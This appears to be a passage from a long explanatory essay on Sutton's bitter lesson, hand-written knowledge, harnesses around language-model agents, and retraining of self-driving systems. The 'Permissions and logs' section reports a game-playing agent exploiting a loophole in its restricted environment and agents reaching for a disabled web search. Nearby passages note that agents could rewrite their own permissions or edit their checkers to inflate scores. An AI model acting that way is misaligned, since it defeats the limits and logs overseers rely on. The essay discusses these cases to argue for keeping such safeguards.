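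Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, makes this precise. If the rule is that dirty things go in the dishwasher, a very short program can produce the answers for a million objects. Random answers can rarely be shortened this way. At most about one in 500,000 random strings of bits can be shortened by 20 bits or more, however long the strings are. So nearly all the cases in Wolpert's average are noise from which no learner could learn anything, unlike real datasets, which compress well.

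A learner that prefers simple rules can exploit this. Under a standard bound that Goldblum and colleagues use, there is a 95% chance that a rule's error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on n training examples by no more than

√((K × ln 2 + ln 20) / 2n),

where K is roughly the length of the rule's shortest description in bits. With 100,000 examples, this comes to about 6 percentage points for a rule of 1,000 bits. For a rule of 100,000 bits it is 59 points, which guarantees nothing useful. The length of the rule matters here, but the subject doesn't, so the same preference can help with dishes, speech and chess.

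To test how broad the preference is, the team rearranged tables of data on topics such as ad clicks and airline delays into images, then trained networks designed for vision on them. The images had no meaningful layout, but the networks still learned rules that provably carried over to new cases. The language model GPT-3 favored simple number sequences over complicated ones, and so did untrained language models with random weights.

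This answers the claim that every problem needs a new learner, but every learner still has built-in assumptions. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that every predictor is biased toward what is simple in some language, so "simple" means little until someone specifies the language. The paper concludes that researchers still have to find out what assumptions are built into their networks. Researchers have found empirically, but not proved, that the assumptions of neural networks suit a very wide range of real problems.

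*Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that the bitter lesson holds only where data are plentiful and conditions stay the same, and that simple methods that encode domain knowledge do better when data are scarce and conditions shift. The bound above supports part of this, since it applies only if the new examples come from the same source as the old ones. But built-in knowledge helps a system through a change only if what it describes stays the same. Otherwise it goes out of date, as happened with XCON, where Digital had to change about half of the rules every year.

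### Where the human work goes

Brooks mainly objects that learning shifts where human ingenuity is needed without reducing it. People still have to design a suitable network and training procedure and assemble the data. Brooks mentions a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. A person would know that stop signs are red, but a camera records different colours for the same red surface depending on the light, and the network had no built-in way to correct for this. Brooks considers it "sleight of hand" to fix the problem with a massive labelled dataset and then say that nobody built in any knowledge.

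The best answer to Brooks's objection is that it matters how often people can reuse the work. Hand-designed visual features helped only with vision, but Goldblum and colleagues point out that many tasks which once had their own specialised methods can now use the same transformer design. The objection is much stronger where every new job needs new data, as in the bowl experiment, which used 100 demonstrations of a single task.

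Brooks also doubted that computation would keep getting cheaper. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a chip at regular intervals, was slowing down, and the computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. AI developers got far more computation anyway, partly by spending more. A February 2026 essay on the economics site Econlib says that private investment in AI in the US could exceed $100 billion a year and compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. So Sutton's forecast held up better than the reason he gave for it. Falling prices help every researcher, but only a few companies can spend on this scale, and Brooks's request to count the total cost is still reasonable.

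### What children and animals start with

People need much less data than most neural networks, and Lake and colleagues attribute this to what they call start-up software. Young infants expect objects to be solid and to continue existing, and they understand that other people have goals. Lake and colleagues compared people with a DeepMind network on the Atari game Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After the equivalent of 924 hours of play, the network scored less than 10% of what a professional game tester scored after about two hours.

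Later versions reached 96%, but they still needed a lot of play. Two of the researchers watched a two-minute video of expert play and then reached the professional's level after at most 15 to 20 minutes of practice. People can also switch to a new goal right away, such as getting the lowest possible score or finishing each level at the last moment, while the network would have needed retraining.

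A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people come to the game with years of experience and the network starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and said this was their point. They deliberately left open whether the start-up software is innate or learned early in life. If children learn it, a machine might too, and programmers wouldn't have to write it. Better general methods have also closed much of the gap. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues introduced EfficientZero, based on MuZero. After two hours of play per game, its median score across 26 Atari games was above the human level, with no intuitive physics or psychology built in.

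Sutton's OaK agent, as The Decoder describes it, is supposed to start without knowledge of any particular world, whereas animals are born with some built-in knowledge of theirs. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (2019), Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, observes that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Two closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Zador concludes that most animal behavior comes from the genome and not from clever learning.

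The genome is too small to contain a full wiring plan of the human brain. It has about 3 billion letters, which can hold 6 billion bits. The brain has about 100 billion neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, and it takes 37 bits to specify which neuron a connection leads to. A full plan would need 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The genome must instead contain compact rules for wiring up a brain, and Zador suspects that this limit favors rules general enough to be useful in many situations.

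Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, tested this idea with artificial networks. They trained a small "genome" network with about 2,000 parameters to generate the roughly 600,000 weights of a network that reads handwritten digits. The generated network got 94% of digits right before any training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one, so a compact code can hold a lot of innate skill. But beyond this head start, the networks didn't learn any faster, and one that could already read digits was slightly slower than a blank one at learning to recognise clothes. In a harder test with photographs, the compressed early layers did help with a new task.

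Nobody wrote the knowledge in those 2,000 parameters or in the deer mouse by hand. Zador suggests that training a neural network corresponds to evolution and individual learning combined, and that "supervised evolution" might be as good a name for it as supervised learning. Marcus rejects this kind of reply on the grounds that calling evolution a form of learning stretches the word until it covers everything. He is right from the point of view of a newborn animal, which has this knowledge before it learns anything. But engineers need to know whether people have to work out the innate knowledge themselves or can leave that to an automatic process. Animals show that a good starting point is valuable and can arise without a designer.

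### Whose knowledge is in a language model

AlphaGo Zero still used a search method that people had written, but it no longer learned from human games. Developers of language models did nearly the reverse, training a generic network on an enormous amount of human writing. This makes it hard to say whether language models support Sutton's argument.

The Econlib essay treats large language models as evidence for Sutton's view, because older language programs relied on rules informed by linguistics, while GPT-3 and its successors use generic designs whose performance depends more reliably on scale than on clever architecture. Sutton was less sure. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that language models clearly exploit massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects systems that learn from experience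 to overtake language models eventually, which would make these models another case where human knowledge helped at first but was later surpassed.

Sutton's underlying objection is that a model that learns to say what people say has no goal and gets no feedback, in normal use, on whether it said the right thing. Patel replied that imitation is a good starting point because it lets a model get some answers right and then learn from those. Training with an answer key does depend on such a start, because a network with random weights would almost never solve a hard maths problem and would have almost no correct answers to learn from. Sutton accepted that one can always begin with human knowledge and add scalable methods later, but said that in practice this has always turned out badly. He speculated that people get locked into the human-knowledge approach.

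AlphaGo Master's defeat fits that pattern, but the Lean-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis from November 2026 doesn't. Claude had learned from human writing, and with guidance from Alpöge it still produced a proof that mathematicians had failed to find for more than 160 years. That is a large counterexample to the general rule that human knowledge at the start holds a system back later. Sutton treats mathematics as a special case, since working out the consequences of assumptions is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves, so his prediction could still come true for robots.

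Anna Rogers, a language-processing researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, asks in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026) whose knowledge the lesson is about. Sutton's essay is about the knowledge of the researchers who build the systems. Rogers recalls a joke by the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek that his recogniser got better every time he fired a linguist. The recogniser still needed recordings of people talking. Language models likewise need no grammar rules from their developers but depend on what millions of other people have written.

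Go is a misleading example here because a program can generate as many games as it needs, from any position, and the result of each one is certain. Text exists only if somebody had a reason to write it, and its quality depends on that reason. Rogers grants that a model can produce artificial examples that teach another model the form of a summary, but those examples can't supply new facts to summarise.

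In the version for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Rogers adds that developers now choose training data to improve scores on particular tests, and likens this to the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand. The essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* quotes a similar remark by Beren Millidge that companies spend billions of dollars paying doctors and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Millidge sees this as a large-scale return of the expert systems era. McDermott's sessions with Digital's engineers served much the same purpose, but he had to turn what they told him into rules and check how the rules interacted, while a network can learn directly from the examples.

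Rogers is most convincing about facts that only people can supply, such as how a language is changing or what a community cares about. In maths and programming, where a program can check the answers, a model can generate much of its own practice, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

### The version that survives

Rogers distinguishes two readings of the bitter lesson. The "hard" reading is that scale is all a developer needs, and the "soft" reading is that approaches relying on human knowledge have historically lost to those relying on computation. The hard reading is wrong because every learner needs assumptions, and language models needed large amounts of text as well as computation. The soft reading is right about domain knowledge that experts write down by hand. Programs for Go, speech and vision got better when developers removed it. The soft reading is less accurate about human examples, which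 language models still depend on, and about broad methods such as tree search, which DeepMind kept in every program from AlphaGo to MuZero. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and doesn't have to hold for the next 70.

Built-in knowledge should rule out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones, a good criterion that a reader suggested in a comment on Brooks's post. The symmetry of atomic forces meets this criterion because no correct answer violates that symmetry. Hand-designed visual features did not meet it because they kept programs from using better features that nobody had thought of.

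Most of what the Texas team told its robot, such as the exact height of the kitchen table, fails this criterion. But a robot could safely start by assuming that a bowl still exists when a jug hides it from the camera. Robots have little data to learn from, so a correct assumption like this helps them more than it would help a program that can play millions of games of Go.

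## Hand-written procedures around language models

People add hand-written knowledge to language-model agents, as they do to robots that learn. An agent runs a language model trained on data, called the backbone model, inside a harness that people have usually written by hand. Because the harness is ordinary software, developers can patch it much as McDermott patched R1.

On its own, a language model only takes in text and produces text. It can't open a file, run a program or retain information between sessions. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness, the software around the model, into five components. For an agent that orders groceries, the system prompt would hold standing instructions, such as a weekly budget. The tool interface defines the actions the agent can take, such as searching the shop. The observation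 component determines how results reach the model, perhaps as a whole web page or as a short list of prices. Context management determines how much of a long session stays in the model's input. The workflow sets the order of steps, such as checking the basket before paying.

These choices greatly affect performance. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a public leaderboard for TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 difficult command-line tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed 58.0% of them in one harness and 81.8% in another.

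### How a harness grows

When an agent makes a mistake, an engineer typically reads the log to find out why, then adds a rule or a tool to prevent a repeat. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project of this kind in which Google's Gemini models played Pokémon, a series of video games about exploring, solving puzzles and fighting battles. The first harness offered little more than screenshots and buttons. People watched the games on a livestream and rewrote the harness where the agent struggled, adding one specialist for finding routes and another for boulder-pushing puzzles. The agent finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025.

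Some patches protect the agent from its own programs. An agent that trains machine-learning models may start a program that uses up the computer's memory, and the computing provider may then shut down the whole session. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) uses a watchdog that stops a program shortly before the memory runs out.

A harness may also need patches when someone changes the model, much as XCON's maintainers had to keep up with changes in Digital's products. Brilliantov and colleagues tried several published harnesses with GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. One harness forced the model to answer through a particular tool, which made the server fail because the model was trying to write out its reasoning first. Another sent the server an empty list of tools, which the server rejected. DeepSeek V4 Flash, at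 its highest reasoning setting, wrote so much before each step that one harness completed only 18.5 attempts per run, compared with 62.8 at the medium setting. On ten tasks, it won no medals at that setting and won medals in 25% of runs at the medium one.

A model can also come to depend on the harness it is trained in. Bai and colleagues trained a small model by trial and error in a single harness, then tested it on professional tasks in Claude Code, which it hadn't been trained in. Its score fell from 6.8% before training to 5.8% after. When they trained it in 18 varied harnesses instead, it scored 14.8%.

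### The strategy that OpenAI dropped

In 2024 OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes the system's hand-designed strategy. Each contest problem has several subtasks that earn points separately, and the model wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. It also wrote programs that generated test inputs. The strategy ran the candidates on 256 of these inputs, grouped the candidates that gave identical outputs, and ranked the groups. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the most the rules allowed, starting with the hardest subtasks.

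The system scored 213 points out of 600. Submitting 50 random candidates would have scored 156 on average, so the selection strategy added 57 points. But when OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the system scored 362 without a selection strategy, just above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. The model had therefore written much better programs than the strategy selected.

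OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a model trained with more reinforcement learning, without this strategy. o3 wrote 1,024 programs per problem, and OpenAI simply submitted the 50 for which it had used the most computation. It scored 396 points. During training, o3 had learned its own way of checking answers. When it was hard to tell whether a fast program was right, o3 often wrote a slow program that tried every possibility, then compared the two programs' outputs on small cases. Engineers had written part of this method into the procedure around o1-ioi.

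This comparison changes the model and the strategy at the same time, and OpenAI gives no score for o3 with the old strategy added. It shows that a better model could win gold without the strategy, but the strategy might still have helped. OpenAI's results on Codeforces, a website for programming contests, separate the effects of the model and the strategy a little better. Without any selection, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807. Throwing out programs that failed the problem's public tests raised it to 2092, and the full strategy raised it to 2214, so one simple rule accounted for 285 of the 407 points gained. The move to o3 added another 510 points.

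Other developers still use such strategies. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA reached gold level on the 2025 IOI problems with a model whose weights anyone can download (*Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, 2025). They had the model write many programs, then grouped these by behaviour and ranked them, much as OpenAI had done. The models described in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) are trained specially for contests, but they still run inside a designed procedure that refines their answers over several rounds. A team with a weaker model and a contest next month has good reason to write a strategy, even if the next model makes it unnecessary.

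### One plain session against elaborate harnesses

To measure what a harness adds, researchers have to keep the language model fixed. Brilliantov and colleagues did this on MLE-bench, a set of past competitions from the data-science website Kaggle. The agent gets data and a task, such as recognising individual whales in photographs or predicting taxi fares in New York. It trains a model and submits predictions, which earn a medal if they would have done well enough in the original competition. Every run used one graphics processor and 12 processor cores, and most lasted 24 hours.

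The first test lasted six hours and compared two ways of using the same model. In the chat version, the model got a description of the data and had to reply with a complete program, which the harness ran, sending back any error message. In the other version, the model worked in a coding session, where it could open files, run code and fix errors. Switching from chat to coding sessions had by far the largest effect in the study. GLM 5.2 and another strong model, Kimi K3, improved greatly, and the smaller Gemma 4 also improved. Much of the chat harness listed folders, previewed files and calculated statistics for every column, and was needed only because the model couldn't look at the data itself.

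The team then tested parts that published harnesses often add. Four versions of the harness ran a series of shorter sessions. Three used a hand-written rule to choose which earlier solution the agent should develop next, such as always the latest or always the best so far, and the fourth started from scratch every time. None of the four did significantly better than another. Brilliantov and colleagues also ran a plain agent, which they call Malena, in a single 24-hour session and let it decide what to try. It won medals in 59.4% of runs on 29 tasks, 6.6 to 11.9 percentage points more than the four other versions. Malena may have done better because it tested all its attempts on the same held-back data, so it could tell which was best. Agents that started afresh each time picked their own test data, which made their scores hard to compare.

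Adding more agents didn't help. The results below are with GLM 5.2 on 14 of the tasks, chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard.

| Setup | Runs that won a medal |
|---|---|
| Plain agent | 55.7% |
| Agent encouraged to delegate work to sub-agents | 45.2% |
| Three agents working in parallel | 52.4% |
| Three parallel agents that can message one another | 33.3% |

Only the drop to 33.3% is statistically significant. The three agents also shared one machine, so they may have interfered with each other, and a team might do better with a separate machine for each agent.

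Malena has one tool for checking the remaining time and the state of the hardware, and another for running jobs in the background. Removing both tools lowered its medal rate on the 29 tasks from 59.4% to 50.6%, while removing only the background-job tool made no significant difference. When the harness sent automatic messages about the elapsed time, the rate fell to 48.9%. So the agent seems to benefit from being able to check the time, but not from automatic updates.

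The team also ran four published harnesses on 30 tasks with the same hardware and time limit. The table gives the share of runs that won a medal.

| Harness | Kimi K3 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malena | 60.0% | 62.5% | 44.4% | 17.8% |
| Arbor | 60.0% | 45.8% | 50.0% | not tested |
| AiScientist | 52.2% | 47.1% | 45.6% | 20.0% |
| MLEvolve | 50.0% | 39.2% | 26.7% | 22.2% |
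| ScienceFlow | not tested | 24.4% | 34.4% | not tested |

Malena's lead over all four harnesses is significant with GLM 5.2. None of them won significantly more medals than Malena with any model, though Arbor tied with it on Kimi K3. With Gemma 4, the weakest model, however, MLEvolve's predictions beat significantly more of the human entries on average (42.9%, against 32.4% for Malena's). MLEvolve keeps a tree of candidate programs and uses a formula to decide which one to work on. A strong model can apparently manage such a search by itself, but a weak one may still benefit from having the search procedure written for it.

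Brilliantov and colleagues built the winning agent themselves, which could have biased the comparison, although they fixed bugs in the other harnesses and tried different settings for them. The models may also have seen old Kaggle solutions in training. Malena and AiScientist had similar results on NatureBench, where agents try to beat results from recent scientific papers. With GLM 5.2, Malena surpassed the published result on 21.7% of tasks and AiScientist on 17.5%. With Kimi K3, the figures were 26.7% and 27.1%. A software engineering study by Sghaier and colleagues, which the team cites, similarly found no significant improvement across 35 harness releases when the model stayed the same.

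### A rule the agent already knew

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, got a different result on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive successor to Chollet's puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small visual games without specific instructions, so the agent has to work out the rules by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with a human reference.

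Rodionov's general agent is OpenAI's coding agent Codex with a short control script. It used the same code for ARC-AGI-3 games, mazes and command-line jobs. Rodionov compared it with an agent written specifically for ARC-AGI-3. The specialised agent sorts its observations by level and attempt, has to keep a written account of how the game works, and uses a script to handle restarts. It has no extra information about any game's rules or solutions, only these added procedures for using information that the general agent also has.

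Rodionov tried two small changes to the general agent. The first replaced an instruction to keep working until the task was done with one to stop and report whenever the agent was unsure. The script replied to these reports with only a reminder of the goal and an instruction to carry on, but average scores still rose in all four configurations.

The second change concerned restarts. The agent's instructions were already to reset a level after losing and to avoid resetting at other times. Rodionov told the agent not to reset at all and had the script reset the level after each loss.

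| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Told to stop and report | With scripted resets too | Agent written for ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

In the first row, scripted resets closed 11.1 points, or 60%, of the 18.3-point gap between the stop-and-report agent and the specialised one. In the last row, they closed 34% of the gap.

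The specialised agent's lead over the general agent fell from 18.3 points with the weakest configuration to 6.9 with the strongest, but the general agent also had much less room to improve. If 100% counts as a perfect score, the specialised procedures removed 28% of the general agent's shortfall with the weakest configuration and 76% with the strongest. By that measure, the procedures became more valuable as the model improved.

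### How both results can be true

The winning agent in the first study looks a lot like the losing agent in the second. Both are single coding sessions with a shell, some files and a script that prompts the agent to continue. The studies therefore share a basic setup but differ on whether adding to it helps.

Familiarity probably explains part of this. People have written a great deal about how to win Kaggle competitions, and developers train models heavily on programming. Brilliantov and colleagues found from Malena's logs that it first built a complete program, then spent the rest of the time trying changes to it, concentrating on combining its best models towards the end. A harness that prescribes such a search adds little. The ARC-AGI-3 games are much less familiar, and an agent has to apply what it has read over hundreds of actions. It may know the rule about resets and still not follow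 it reliably. Useful information doesn't always help, either. In Rodionov's maze tests, playing seven tutorial mazes first lowered the general agent's score with GPT-5.5 at high effort from 50.9% to 46.7%, though it helped in some other configurations.

The published harnesses also have a broader role than the reset script. They mostly prescribe how to explore possible solutions, which a strong model can work out in its own way. The script only decides when to reset, and a fixed rule works well for that. That rule may not be the best one, since an agent that recognizes a hopeless attempt could save actions by resetting early.

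Neither study separates the effect of better procedures from that of extra computation. Brilliantov and colleagues matched the hours and the hardware, but not the amount of text the model processed. With GLM 5.2, that text cost about $12 per run for Malena and $2 for AiScientist, because Malena's single long session keeps sending its whole history back to the model. In Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 tests, the agents with higher scores always cost more. Scripted resets tripled the cost with GPT-5.5 at high effort, so extra computation could explain much of the gain in score. With GPT-5.6-sol, the resets raised the cost by only 5–11%. Success can also raise the cost, because an agent that gets past a level has another one to play. A cleaner experiment would give every agent the same computing budget and vary only the procedure.

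### Agents that repair their own harness

After Pokémon Blue, the Gemini team stopped writing specialists by hand and gave the agent tools for making its own. The agent revised its harness throughout the next game, mostly changing a few parts for navigation and battles. Its battle instructions grew, then shrank, and eventually became a short master procedure that called named checks. R1 changed in a similar way when McDermott's team rewrote it with fewer rules.

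Karten and colleagues then automated the process. In Continual Harness, the model stops at regular intervals to check the log of its recent play for signs of failure, such as walking in circles. It then edits its own instructions, specialists, skills and memory and continues the same game. On Pokémon Emerald, the strongest Gemini model reached all the milestones for a median of $130, while the same model with a minimal harness reached 98% for $215. On the early part of the game, these self-made harnesses closed most of the gap to an expert-written one. The weakest model did worse when it edited its own harness, reaching only 3–13% of the milestones, compared with 20% with the minimal harness.

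In Meta-Harness, by Lee and colleagues, one agent repairs the harness (the code around a language model) and a separate agent uses it. The repairer is a coding agent that reads the code, scores and full logs of all earlier harnesses, works out why they failed, and writes a new one. A typical run tries about 60 harnesses in a few hours. In a text classification test, the typical harness reached 50.0% accuracy when the coding agent could read the logs and about 35% when it had only scores or summaries. On one of the datasets, which asks for the criminal charges that fit a case, the best harness was 45% accurate on new cases, compared with 29% for a leading hand-written one.

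Meta-Harness's result on TerminalBench-2 is less impressive. It passed 76.4% of the tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, and Terminus-KIRA, a hand-built harness it had started from, passed 74.7%, a difference of about one and a half tasks out of 89. Another hand-built harness had scored 81.8%. Lee and colleagues also used the same 89 tasks for the search and the final score.

In *Harness-R1*, Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model specifically to write patches. This "engineer" reads about an agent's failures and writes code that can act at four points: when a task starts, before the agent makes a decision, before its action takes effect (when the code can correct or block the action, for example), and after the result comes back. The agent then attempts all the same tasks again, including the ones it had passed. The engineer's reward is the change in the fraction of tasks completed, so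 an improvement from four out of ten to six gives a reward of 0.2, and a patch that fixes three tasks but breaks three others gives a reward of zero.

The trained engineer's patches raised the agent's average success on simulated shopping, household and database tasks from 44.3% to 53.6%. Patches from the best of six much larger models without this training raised it to only 48.8%. The trained engineer's patches also raised the success of twenty other agents by about 7 points on average. But while success on household tasks that involved cleaning something rose from 16.9% to 58.4%, it fell from 47.5% to 39.3% on those that involved putting away two objects.

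Training the agent raised average success to 59.2%, more than patching its harness did. Doing both raised it to 64.2%, which suggests that the two methods fix partly different problems.

### Reliability or new abilities

A better harness can make an agent more reliable at tasks it can already do, or let it do tasks it couldn't do before. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, distinguished these effects by letting agents try each task many times. An agent that succeeds on one attempt in ten will almost certainly succeed at least once in 64 attempts, since the chance of failing every time is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. If a new harness raises its success rate to nine in ten, the agent becomes far more useful, but it could already do the task with the old harness.

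In a test on criminal charges, most of the gain from Meta-Harness came from solving cases more reliably that the original harness could already solve on some attempts. Accuracy on a single attempt rose by 25 percentage points, but over 64 attempts the improved harness solved 56 of 100 cases at least once, compared with 53 for the original. It solved 49 of those 53 and seven others. A larger model in the original harness solved 60.

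The harness can also prevent a model from answering a question it is capable of answering. One question in another test was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched for a first batch of pages and then used the question itself as the second search, so in 128 attempts it never found the producer's page. The repaired harness instead used the name found in the first search. It found the page in 125 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122.

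Kim and colleagues also compared improving the harness with using more computation. On tasks in simulated phone apps, an improved harness with medium reasoning effort came close to the original harness with high effort, so harness repair can replace some extra computation. On the hard tasks, however, the improved harness with medium effort never did better than the original with high effort.

### Who is doing the patching now

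These experiments count against one part of Sutton's case against patching, the claim that fixing failures with code is a bad way to improve a machine, because patches still helped an agent that had already received further training. They are consistent with his other complaint, that people have to find and fix every error, since machines that patch their own code are what he was asking for. The specify-and-patch cycle continues, but a program now carries out much of it.

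Learned systems also write a lot of task-specific code themselves. o3 wrote slow checking programs that were each useful for one contest problem. The Pokémon agent solved a puzzle about switches by writing down what every combination would do. In both cases, a general system created a representation for the task and wrote the program. Weng wanted machines to create such representations for themselves, though here they are readable code and notes instead of part of the machine's internal memory. Lee and colleagues count readability as an advantage, since a person can spot a brittle rule in code much more easily than in a network's weights.

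The results fit Sutton's verification principle well. The Harness-R1 engineer learned from what happened when the agent tried again, and it improved results on all three benchmarks. The larger models wrote plausible patches without that training, but Gemini 3.5 Flash's patches left average success unchanged. Continual Harness edits mid-game and can't replay the same stretch to test an edit, which may be one reason the weakest model made its own performance worse. *Self-Harness* (2026) describes an agent that accepts a change to its own harness only after regression tests, which rerun tasks to check that nothing has got worse. Its final harness performed better in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, including on tasks it hadn't used while making changes.

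Regression tests matter because self-written patches can interact just as R1's rules did. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) treats self-patching as a form of continual learning and measures whether old abilities survive later edits, even though the model's weights never change. A machine can rerun a thousand old tasks after every patch, which XCON's maintainers couldn't do by hand. Testing makes the interactions much easier to find, though it doesn't remove them.

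Machines now do much of the repair work, but people still supply the tests that define failure. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), an overview of these methods, assumes that a checker outside the agent marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In this setup, the agent can read the checker but not change it, because otherwise it could raise its score by editing the checker.

### Permissions and logs

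Studies of harnesses usually measure success at the task. That is a fair way to judge parts that make up for a model's weakness, such as the reset script, but other parts exist for people's benefit. Permissions limit what the agent may do and logs record what it did, and both can be worth keeping even if they don't improve the agent's score. Brilliantov and colleagues let their agents run only commands from a short list and, on the Kaggle tasks, never told them the final test scores. They didn't test the agents without these limits, and a higher medal rate would not have justified removing them.

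Developers can distinguish procedures that make up for a model's weaknesses from those that restrict its actions by imagining a better model. If a model always reset the game at the right moment, the reset script would be unnecessary. A network restriction would still be useful, perhaps more so, because a more capable agent is better at finding ways around it. The Pokémon agent found a loophole in its restricted coding environment and turned it into a general tool for pressing buttons. That was harmless in a video game, but a similar workaround in a company's payment system could cause harm.

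Rodionov's experiment shows why logs are needed as well. The agents ran in isolated containers and could connect only to the service that supplied the model. Rodionov had also turned off web search and hidden the names of the games so that agents couldn't look them up. But Codex could still search the web through another feature. An audit of the logs found that agents had tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs. Rodionov excluded all five batches that contained an attempt, successful or not, and then switched the feature off, which was another patch, but one that would have been needed however much the model improved.

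An agent that can rewrite its harness could in principle rewrite its permissions. *Prime Agent* (2026) describes a harness that prevents some of this by keeping the basic instructions fixed and letting the agent only add to them. The harness records what prompted each edit and what the edit was supposed to achieve. It also keeps old versions, so if a skill the agent wrote starts causing problems, people can find it and restore what was there before.

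## Repairing learned systems in use: cars and robots

Engineers have to change the behaviour of a self-driving car's neural network indirectly, mostly by changing what it learns from. They can't find and delete the line that caused a mistake, as people can in a harness, because the network has no such line. The weights behind a mistake at one junction also help determine how the car drives everywhere else.

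### Training a fault away

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how it repairs its driving model. Suppose the cars brake too late for cyclists emerging from behind parked vans. A program called the Critic searches recordings of past trips and flags poor driving. Waymo then generates a better response to each flagged event, such as slowing down before the van, and trains the model on these responses. The new version must drive through simulated streets, where the Critic checks whether the fault is gone. Waymo releases it to the cars once a safety review finds no unreasonable risk.

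Waymo (2026) built a simulator that can generate events too rare to record on the road, such as a tornado or an elephant in the street. The simulator is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes.

Retraining differs from editing a rule in several ways.

| | Editing a rule | Retraining a network |
|---|---|---|
| What people can target | One condition in one rule | A set of example situations |
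| What else may change | Rules that interact with it | Potentially any behaviour |
| How they know the fault is gone | Reading, tests, sometimes a proof | Tests and experience on the road |

Retraining can still be the better repair. McDermott's patches to R1 covered the situations he and the experts had thought of. But a network that has learned to slow down for cyclists behind vans may also slow down for a child behind a truck, though nobody can tell from its weights whether it will.

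Tests give only a statistical answer. Suppose the retrained car passes 3,000 varied cyclist tests in a row. A car that still failed once in 1,000 cases would have only a 5% chance of doing this, so the retrained car's true failure rate is probably below one in 1,000. The engineers can't conclude that the rate is zero, and their estimate holds only for situations like the ones they tested.

Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) warns that without a good Critic, the driving model risks "grading its own homework". However, Waymo derives the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from one large model. If the large model misreads a pattern of flashing lights, the Critic could miss the resulting violation.

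### Changing anything changes everything

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google applied the term "technical debt" to the maintenance of learned systems. In software engineering, the term means the extra work that shortcuts cause later. Their best-known warning was that "changing anything changes everything". A learned model mixes its inputs, so if a team improves one sensor and retrains, the model may use the other sensors differently. Digital could at least divide XCON's rules into modules, which is much harder to do with a learned model's weights.

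Much of this technical debt is in ordinary code. Sculley and colleagues estimated that a mature system might contain at most 5% learning code, while the rest moves data in and out and connects the parts. That split is even more uneven than the one in engineers' folklore about error-handling code in older robots, though both are rough estimates.

They also described the tempting shortcut of training a second, smaller model to correct a faulty model's output instead of retraining the faulty one. Improving the original model later may then make the whole system worse, because the second model still corrects for errors that no longer occur.

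Later researchers studied what an update breaks. If the old version of a model handles 970 of 1,000 test scenes correctly and the new version handles 980, the update may have fixed ten scenes and broken none, or fixed 25 and broken 15. Yan, Xiong and colleagues at Amazon, in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), called newly broken cases "negative flips" and found them even where average accuracy had improved. They reduced the number by training the new model to stay close to the old one on cases the old one got right. This probably makes the update safer, but it also limits how different the new version can be.

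### Tesla's rules and Waymo's

Tesla has gone very far in removing hand-written code from its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). The usual version requires a person behind the wheel to supervise. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, quoted by InsideEVs, said that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ code and version 12 had "basically none of that". No line of code in version 12 mentioned roundabouts, but during Musk's demonstration the car waited at one for two approaching cars and then drove on. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla replaced the written driving commands for city driving first and the remaining ones at the end of September 2024.

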